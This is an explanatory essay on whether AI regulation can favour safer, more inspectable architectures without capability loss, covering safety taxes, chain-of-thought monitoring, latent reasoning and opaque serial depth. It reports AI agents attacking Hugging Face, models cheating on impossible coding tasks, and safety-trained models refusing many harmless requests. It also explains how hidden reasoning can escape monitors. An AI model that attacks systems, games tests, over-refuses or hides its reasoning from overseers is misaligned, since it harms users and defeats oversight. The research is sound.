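# Whether regulation can steer AI development toward safer architectures without capability loss

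## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some researchers and policymakers hold that governments can steer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) research toward designs that are easier to inspect, verify or limit, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as the ones companies would otherwise have built. This assumes both that rules change what engineers build and that a safer design exists with little loss of capability, and either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

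Versions of the claim have circulated in AI policy since at least 2023. A concrete case arose in September 2026, when safety researchers objected to the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that they feared other developers would extend the design until nobody could read how AI systems reason. What a government could do about such a design depends on what "design" means in a language model.

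### From text to text

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The cutoff is a matter of convention, and many proposals base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a framework for developers who train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

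Nearly every frontier language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's list is updated with information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a further calculation transforms the result. If H₀ is all the lists at the bottom of the stack and f₁, f₂ and so on are the layers, then H₁ = f₁(H₀), H₂ = f₂(H₁), and so on up to the top layer, L. The numbers in H_L give a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

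The number of layers is fixed, so a model with 100 layers performs 100 consecutive steps of calculation before it outputs a token. Many problems need more than that. Developers therefore train "reasoning models" to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. With a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, the same model can perform up to 100,000 consecutive steps, but any sequence longer than 100 steps has to pass through written text.

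People can read a model's chain of thought. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) describes a July 2025 position paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions proposed monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that this visibility may not last and asked developers to consider how their development decisions affect it.

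Some of those decisions concern architecture, which is how a model's parts connect and how information flows through them. Recurrent depth, for example, is an architectural change that sends the numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text and later by rewarding good answers. Safeguards are added to a trained model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a second model that monitors for problems. Deployment determines who can use the system and what tools it has. A model that can send email and move money poses a different risk from the same model run in isolation, even though the architecture is identical.

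Models may write their reasoning down because they must (necessity) or because they tend to (propensity). According to the paper Crouse describes, it is unclear how much of today's readable reasoning comes from each. Necessity depends largely on architecture, because the number of steps a model can take without writing limits what it can do silently, while propensity comes from training. A rule about architecture could therefore preserve the necessity without preserving the propensity.

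Some authors group architecture with training. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), a paper in favour of models whose inner workings people can trace, contrasts both with fixes added afterwards. Its example is a model made of traceable modules, where a regulator could confirm, without retraining anything, that the decision rules respect anti-discrimination norms. Advocates of safer architectures have this kind of benefit in mind, where an inspector could examine how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

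### Steering, slowing, licensing and banning

Steering here means changing which design companies build. Economists make a similar argument about the uses of AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises the economist Daron Acemoglu's proposal that governments tax labour and capital equally and subsidise research on AI that complements workers, so that firms lose the automatic cost advantage of replacing people. These policies would change which inventions are profitable without telling anyone what to invent.

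Most of the prominent American proposals of 2026 would not steer developers toward safer architectures. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "steer" figuratively when he wrote that the industry needs to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists what he asked for, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. That wait would apply regardless of the model's architecture.

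Licensing makes release conditional on approval. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, at first with the companies' voluntary cooperation. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, passing could later become a condition of entry to the US market. Anthropic's June framework would go further and let a government agency block or withdraw models. Both proposals apply to finished models. By then the company has already chosen the architecture and spent the money, so a licence can influence design only through what developers expect the next test to be. Amodei's November proposal would apply somewhat earlier, because it would require a risk assessment before training begins.

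A ban removes an option altogether. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

In practice these categories overlap. A ban on one design steers the industry if a good substitute exists, but otherwise only slows it. Likewise, a rule that requires a design with a large safety tax (the performance lost, or the extra compute or time needed, to make a system safe) is in effect a slowdown. Steering differs from slowing as a policy in its promise of little or no capability loss.

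A government could also pursue safety without regulating architecture. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller "analog" trained on the same data and objectives, so that outsiders can study the small model and apply the lessons to the large one. The paper claims this would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation. Like the architectural claim, the proposal aims for safety with little sacrifice, but it lets developers choose the frontier model's design.

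### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had little faith that bans could stop technologies able to destroy humanity. He argued that in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could destroy humanity. He allowed that for ozone-destroying chemicals, a ban that some people break may be enough. He thought people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed holding back the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He called this differential technological development. Under this approach, for example, vaccines and sensors should advance faster than biological weapons.

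Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up also included superintelligence, because it might help with all the other dangers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would put it on such a list today. He takes this as one of several signs that it is often unclear which technologies are safer. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people.

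Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a tool for governments and research funders. It proposes delaying technologies that raise a risk and advancing three kinds that lower it: safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Its main example is low-emission energy. Anders Sandberg's chapter of the same name, which builds on the joint paper, gives carbon capture as an example of a safety technology because it makes a fossil-fuel plant less harmful, whereas a low-emission source replaces the plant. By these definitions, a filter on a chatbot's output is a safety technology and a safer architecture is a substitute. Customers will want the old technology back if the substitute can't do the same job, so any proposal about architecture raises the question of capability loss.

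Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that differential technology development requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They find only that both are sometimes possible. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* called the approach a "responsible innovation principle", while the revised text more modestly calls it a "consideration" and describes it as one way to generate options that still need a fuller assessment.

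Sandberg also reviewed a long list of past bans and found none that was fully effective. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the technology is light and easy to spread, when the incentives to have it are strong, and when many parties are involved. AI has features of both groups. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but the architecture is an idea and some code. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed largely because algorithms and code travel easily. In favour of steering, Sandberg adds that bans affect research and commercialisation more than the technologies themselves, because researchers and firms mostly want to stay within the law.

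The proposal that explicitly called for safer architectures was *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It proposed a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work). Member states would prohibit everyone else from training models above a compute threshold, which the paper suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers inside the institution would pursue the "differential technological development of safe architectures", in the words of a section heading. They would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and rework them to be more interpretable and more bounded. They would try to match existing capabilities with a design they could prove safe, and only then expand slowly. If they could not prove a design safe,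 they would stop building and wait.

Hausenloy and colleagues expected a "safety tax" and acknowledged that "we currently lack substantial empirical evidence supporting safer architectures". They named two candidates: Cognitive Emulations, which would keep a system predictable by imitating human-like processes, and the Open Agency model, which separates a system's model of the world from its planning and acting. In a footnote, they conceded that neither can compete with black-box systems given more compute. They also saw that the research could backfire, because a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller black box would make the largest black boxes even stronger if it leaked. Nielsen's ambiguity therefore applies even to a programme meant purely for safety.

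The MAGIC proposal does not support the claim that regulation can steer AI development without capability loss, because it accepts the loss and relies on a worldwide moratorium to keep anyone from exploiting it. The proposal expresses hope that the gap might close with time, as it did for unleaded petrol, which by its account started out less competitive than leaded petrol and overtook it once governments restricted leaded petrol. Two years later, some of the safer designs were still only expected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI hardware to enforce international rules, calls it plausible that researchers will discover specific design choices that address safety concerns. It also mentions the more drastic option of avoiding independent, general-purpose agents and building AI only to work out what is true.

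### Six premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs all of the following.

1. Some designs are measurably safer than others. A test has to show the difference; a good story about why a design ought to be safe is not enough.
2. At least one of those designs costs little capability, and goes on costing little as models grow.
3. Developers would not choose that design unprompted. If they would, the rule changes nothing.
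4. Rules redirect research. Faced with a restriction, companies put their inventive effort into the permitted designs, instead of moving abroad or complying on paper.
5. Regulators can name the safe property in a rule and check whether a given model has it.
6. The effect survives competition from companies and countries that the rule does not bind.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were all independent, the whole argument would have about a 26 percent chance of holding. The premises are not really independent, though. If a safer design loses almost no capability, rivals gain little by refusing it, which makes the premise about competition more plausible. But then it is harder to explain why developers have not already adopted the design, and an advocate has to give a reason other than capability loss.

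Most of the dispute is about capability loss, verification and foreign competitors. The MAGIC proposal, which favored safer architectures, gave up the premise that they need not reduce capability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that credibly showing a model contains no dangerous mechanism is still a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights anyone can download. Common Dreams reports a related complaint about Amodei's November proposal from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so regulators could end up approving unsafe work. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model regardless of origin but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. Fewer people deny outright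 that rules redirect research, and the argument there is more about how far and how fast.

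## What counts as capability loss

Suppose a company trains two models on the same budget, one with the best design it can find and one with a safer design. The first answers 83 percent of a set of test questions correctly and the second 80 percent. The safer design would also reach 83 percent with twice the compute, but the company won't have that much for another three months, and by then some of its customers will have gone to a rival. The lower score, the extra compute, the delay and the lost customers are all measures of the same safety tax. Losing three points may sound trivial when doubling the computing bill does not, so anyone who promises "little or no capability loss" has to say which measure they mean.

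Let P(C) be the performance of the best unrestricted design trained with compute C, and let S(C) be the performance of the safer design trained with the same compute.

- Performance loss at equal compute is P(C) − S(C).
- Extra compute for equal performance is the multiple m for which S(mC) = P(C).
- Delay is the time a developer needs to get from C to mC.
- Lost revenue is what the developer would have earned with the unrestricted design, minus what it earns with the safer one.

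Anyone who knows m and how fast compute grows can work out the delay. Revenue also depends on what rivals sell and on how easily customers can switch.

A developer pays for training once, but a design may also need more compute every time someone uses it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring the alignment tax by this running cost. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100 percent. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gave 40 percent because he did not subtract the answer the model would have written anyway.) He thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption.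 He noted that the products also differed in other ways. For AI systems that do safety research and don't compete for customers, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

The tax is zero when m = 1 and negative when m is below 1, which means the safer design is also the better one. A developer has no reason to avoid a design with zero tax, but no commercial reason to switch to it either. A negative tax gives the developer a commercial reason to switch. Some definitions don't distinguish these two cases. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax on a model's reasoning as [J(θ₀) − J(θ)]₊, where J(θ₀) is the model's average score before safety training and J(θ) is its average score afterwards. The plus sign sets negative results to zero, so a model that improves has the same tax as one that stays the same.

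It also matters whether the loss is fixed or a lag. If it is fixed, the safer design never gains certain capabilities however much compute it gets, and no m exists. If it is a lag, the safer design reaches every level that unrestricted designs reach, only later. A single comparison can't distinguish the two, because a constant lag behind an improving frontier looks like a permanent gap in scores. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an index built from many benchmarks, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A three-month lag would therefore appear as a gap of about 3.5 points. That is slightly less than the 4 points between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162) in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

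### From extra compute to months

Developers get more out of AI training each year because they use more computing power and because their software improves, so that the same compute produces a better model. Researchers multiply these two kinds of growth and call the result effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, then after d years it has grown by g^d. The safer design reaches today's unrestricted level when g^d = m, which gives

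d = ln(m) / ln(g).

Compute is growing fivefold a year and software efficiency is improving threefold, so effective compute grows by a factor of g = 15 a year. A safer design that needs twice the compute to reach the same capability is therefore ln(2)/ln(15) = 0.26 years behind, or about three months.

| Compute the safer design needs (m) | g = 15 (compute 5×, software 3×) | g = 50 (compute 5×, software 10×) | g = 3 (compute frozen, software 3×) |
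|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13 days | 9 days | 1 month |
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months | 7.6 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 14 months | 4.2 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of m, so it increases much more slowly than the compute required. A design with m = 100 needs fifty times as much compute as one with m = 2, but its delay is less than seven times as long.

Fivefold annual growth in compute describes the recent past well. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth since 2020 is four- to sixfold a year, and using either end would change the three-month delay by only about a week. That pace may not last, though, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Training runs have also been getting longer, but Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest duration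 that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027. If compute growth fell to 2.5 times a year, g would be 7.5 and a doubling would mean a four-month delay.

The figure for software is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, but it measures how little compute later models need to match a level already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first. Threefold is therefore a cautious choice, and the real delays could be shorter than the g = 15 column indicates.

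The frozen-compute column may instead understate the delay. Ho suspects that much of the measured software progress comes from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. If he is right, software would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing. If software efficiency doubled each year, a design with m = 2 would be a full year behind. Either way, the same tax would last much longer if a government froze compute while requiring a safer design.

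The formula assumes that m is the same for small and large models. *Safety tax functions* argues for letting the tax vary with capability. If m doubles every time compute grows tenfold, the safer design falls another 3.6 months behind each year, whatever the value of g, and a three-month lag grows to 21 months in five years. But m may shrink instead if engineers get better at building the safer design. A test on one small model can't show how m will change with scale.

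A single m also assumes an equal tax on every task, and the measurements so far contradict that.

### What safety training has cost

Most measurements of capability loss are of training methods, because researchers can compare one model before and after extra training with little compute. Comparing two architectures properly requires training two large models from scratch. The figures below are therefore indirect evidence about architecture.

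The safety tax was first called the "alignment tax", where alignment means making an AI system do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to *Current work in AI alignment*, a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what he wants and making it competent. EA Forum's *alignment tax* says people can either find the will to accept the tax or try to reduce it, for instance by speeding up work on algorithms that are easier to align. Steering developers toward safer architectures would be one way to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the tax in machine learning.

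An early case was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike reports that its scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests, and that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. The training also made the model much more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although Leike cautions that this comparison leaves out legitimate requests that a model's safeguards might refuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models reduced them most effectively.

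Reasoning models at first lost much more capability from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such questions. When the examples consisted of a short stock thought and a flat refusal, harmful answers fell to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. The ordinary model on which s1.1-32B was built scored 40.8 percent, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. Examples with longer reasoning reduced accuracy only to 56.3 percent but left harmful answers at 31 percent. Training another model, LIMO32B, on those longer examples lowered its score on a science test by eight points and slightly increased its harmful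 answers.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. But their safety training took ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so their results are a poor guide to how much capability a model would lose under careful safety training.

In a more careful effort in 2026, Sun and colleagues trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculated the weight changes that would improve safety and those that would improve reasoning, then subtracted any part of the safety change that would have harmed reasoning. They prove that this removes the loss to a first approximation, with a remainder that depends on the square of the step size. Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a model with 14 billion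 weights and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, whose average safety score rose from 44 to 93. On a model with 671 billion weights, the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

These averages suggest that safety training causes almost no capability loss, but they leave out refusals of harmless requests, which users would notice. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused about 5 percent of harmless requests in tests designed to catch excessive caution. The version whose safety scores match the headline results refused 48 percent. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22 percent, with slightly lower safety scores. So the paper is good evidence that safety training need not damage reasoning, but weaker evidence that it need not make a model less useful.

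Losses can also vary widely between tasks after identical training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), eight runs of the same preference training lowered scores by an average of 0.55 points on an extraction task, 3.5 on a task involving JSON data, and 30 on a routing task. The average loss across the three tasks, about 11 points, is not close to the loss on any of them.

A net figure can also hide gains and losses that partly cancel out. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 before and after post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, on 121,305 questions about grammar. Only the raw model was right on 14.5 percent of the questions, and only the finished model was right on 2.9 percent, for a net loss of 11.6 percentage points. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*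 (2026) cites further losses that accuracy scores can miss. Aligned models give less varied answers and are worse at judging how likely they are to be right.

The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, objects that the existing studies measure different things under different conditions and don't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues' results favour the second view for reasoning.

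Developers can also intervene earlier, while a model is still learning from ordinary text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1 percent invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. The models chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of test scenarios, down from 45 percent without the added documents, and their average score across seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points. The length of the delay this loss represents depends on how much compute developers would need to recover those points.

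In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured capability loss as extra compute, and their method comes closest to a change of architecture. They reserved part of a small network for biology, arranged the training so that biology texts changed only that part, and then set that part's weights to zero. The network needed 6 percent more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge, not counting the biology it lost. With g = 15, that is a delay of about eight days, if the figure holds for models thousands of times larger.

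### When the hazard is the capability

The purpose of that experiment was to remove the biology, and it shows why a design can't always be made safer without capability loss. If a system is dangerous because of something it can do, a design that makes it safe also makes it less capable, by definition.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured such a case. They removed words about medicine from the training text, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have any. Their largest filtered model scored at about chance on two medical exams, and an unfiltered model could match its performance on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the compute. They found no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of other subjects, including biology. So m was about 1 for most subjects and 7,000 for medicine,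 which is a delay of more than three years by the formula at g = 15. The multiple for medicine also grew with model size, which is good for a safety measure but means a growing loss for anyone who wants medical advice.

The good and bad uses of long autonomous action are harder to separate than those of medicine. A system that can work alone for days might finish a software project over a weekend, or it might carry out a cyberattack or pursue a misunderstood instruction while nobody is watching. All three take the same abilities to plan, remember what has been done and recover from mistakes. A design that stops a system from working unsupervised for more than an hour would remove the good uses along with the bad ones. This loss would be fixed, since more compute would not, and should not, get around the limit.

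"Little or no cost" can still apply here, but only in a narrower sense. It could mean no loss on the remaining tasks, as with Rathi and Radford's filter. That would be less useful for autonomy than for medicine, because people want autonomy in nearly every line of work.

"Without capability loss" could also mean that people get the same results in another way. Suppose a system needs a person to check it for five minutes after every hour of a 40-hour job. The checks take three hours and twenty minutes in total. A benchmark that tests the system alone would show a severe loss, while the customer would pay for the checker's time and wait longer for the result. Whether that expense and delay are small depends on what the job is worth.

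*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests using costly, very safe systems only for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If safe systems cost ten times as much to run and handle 1 percent of otherwise similar tasks, the total running cost rises by 9 percent. If they cost a hundred times as much, the total roughly doubles. But someone has to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand, which is difficult, especially when a long autonomous job may only become dangerous halfway through.

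Losing an ability is a capability loss even if the ability would have caused more harm than good. Some advocates might defend a rule on the grounds that it prevents more harm than good, and that may be an excellent reason for it, but they would still be conceding the loss, as the MAGIC proposal did.

The total loss depends on how much weight each task gets, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about it. A company that sells a coding assistant would hardly miss the medical knowledge that Rathi and Radford's model lacks, but a hospital would have no use for the model. Developers know most about the size of m, but they have an interest in exaggerating it if they oppose a rule and in understating it if they sell the safer design. Customers can judge what a missing ability is worth to them, but many of the people an accident would hurt are not customers. Testers who have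 access to both designs and no stake in the result should therefore do the measuring. Choosing which abilities to give up is a political decision, and the government that makes the rule must be accountable for it.

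## Readable reasoning against hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out their work in text that an overseer can read. Newer designs let a model do more of that work in its internal numbers, which nobody can read. Comparing these designs is the clearest current test of the first two premises, because researchers have measured how much a monitor learns from written reasoning and have a rough idea of what developers gain by hiding some of it.

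### Why models write their reasoning down

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. Suppose a model with 100 layers computes an intermediate result at layer 90. Later tokens can use that result only from layer 91 upward, which leaves ten layers of computation. If the problem needs more than that, the model has to write the result down as text, because only text goes back in at the first layer.

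Text carries far less information than the internal numbers a model uses to produce it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a model that chooses among 151,936 tokens and uses lists of 2,048 numbers. Choosing one token conveys about 17 bits of information. The list that produced the token takes up 32,768 bits, at 16 bits per number, and the token carries almost none of that detail back to the bottom layer.

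Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, also give a theoretical reason to expect hard problems to need many steps in sequence. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are right, certain problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, including a standard form of planning, have no short parallel solution. A model needs more layers or written notes to solve these problems, and making it wider doesn't help.

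Developers chose to have models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, because it improved the answers. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the first convincing results at OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, to mid-2023. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls the method "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety. OpenAI has said that reading the reasoning helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, chains of thought were one of the few ways to work out what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn.

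So longer reasoning improved the answers and gave overseers more to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the position paper described earlier, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety but acknowledged that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. Its first author, Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, later gave two reasons why monitoring works. One is necessity, and the other is that models are bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to (Korbak, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*). He listed four things that could stop it working: reasoning that drifts away from legible English, training that puts direct pressure on the text, training that affects it indirectly, and a move to architectures that reason without text. He thought the last was probably the most worrying.

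### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning, popularly called neuralese, is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in text. The most direct version is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. A model normally picks a token and sends only that token back to its bottom layer. With Coconut, it sends back the top layer's whole list of numbers as the next input. A model that does this 1,000 times performs as many consecutive steps as it would with a 1,000-token chain of thought, but those steps produce no text to read.

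Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, is a milder change. It repeats layers before each written word, which adds hidden work, but that work can't build up indefinitely from word to word as it does in Coconut.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, describes a version that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, four middle layers that repeat, and two closing layers. They varied the number of repeats at random during training, so users can choose 8, 32 or 64 repeats when they run the model. With 64 repeats, the model applies 260 layers to every token but stores only eight. Scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight repeats, while scores on mathematics and programming improved with more.

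Other developers have looped their models less. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, and its developers decided that the small improvement from a third pass wasn't worth the extra computation. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics without increasing how much information the model could store. Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons why nobody loops a model a million times: every loop uses compute that could have gone to more written reasoning, and models learn to reason largely from human writing, which contains no examples of long reasoning in a machine's internal numbers.

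The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, feeds the top layer's numbers back into the bottom layer along with the written word when it processes the next token, so the text a reader sees is only part of what the model passes back. In tests on a model with 1 billion weights, the written reasoning on mathematics problems got shorter with no loss of accuracy. That effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence that hidden reasoning can replace written reasoning in a finished product.

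### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare these designs by counting elementary steps. Counting layers works poorly, partly because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer. They treat a model's whole computation as a circuit, a network of small operations that each combine at most two numbers, and mark the points a person could read, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same result. Without the size limit, a gigantic table of every possible input and answer would count as a shallow version of any model. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper limits.

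Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and turns negative results into zero, which takes two steps. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and removes negatives (one step), for a total of four. The output takes three. The depth is

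2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Now loop the second hidden layer so that it runs three times. The depth rises to

2 + (3 × 4) + 3 = 17,

although the network has no new weights. If a person could read the four numbers after every pass, the longest hidden stretch would be only six steps, from the input to the end of the first pass.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

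D ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the lists of numbers, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. With lists of 2,048 numbers and a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer contributes 44 + 12 + 17 = 73 steps. The table applies this figure to five hypothetical models.

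| Design | Layers stored | Layers applied without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22 | 22 | 1,606 |
| The same layers, looped twice | 22 | 44 | 3,212 |
| Ordinary model with twice as many layers | 44 | 44 | 3,212 |
| Two opening layers, four looped 64 times, two closing | 8 | 260 | 18,980 |
| Coconut-style reasoning for 1,000 steps | 22 | 22,000 | 1,606,000 |

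Looping 22 layers twice gives the same depth as building 44 layers, so by this measure a looped model is no worse than an ordinary model of equal depth. But looping lets a developer make a model much deeper without storing more weights. The depth of ordinary models has grown slowly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, which ranged from 4,490 steps for the one with about 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with about 27 billion. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text and is deeper than 17,000 steps.

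The result depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a passage all at once and then revises it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), calculated that it is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if what passes between revisions is unreadable, and 1.1 times as deep if it is readable.

Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the depth of their models. They count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since added new symbols or turned the tokens into a code for something else. Anyone who knows the planned architecture and training method can therefore calculate the depth before training starts. However, the text still counts as readable if later training turns it into gibberish. The measure can also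 exaggerate depth by counting long chains of very small calculations, which is why it gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

### How much a monitor learns

A model's depth limits how much it can work out without writing down its reasoning. To find out how much an overseer can learn from that writing, OpenAI built a set of 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which it announced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the full account. In most of the tests, a second model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the tested model's output and tries to predict something about that model's behaviour. The evaluations differ in how the researchers establish the right answer.

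In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the result. Suppose a model guessing among four options picks a particular one 25 percent of the time, but picks it 85 percent of the time when given a hint pointing to it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71 percent of the answers that match it, so a good monitor should find signs of the hint's influence in at least 71 percent of those answers.

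Process tests use problems with few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts identified three ways to get the answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of the three in the model's reasoning. Outcome tests include programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so a model that passes the checks must have cheated. The researchers then test whether the monitor detected the cheating.

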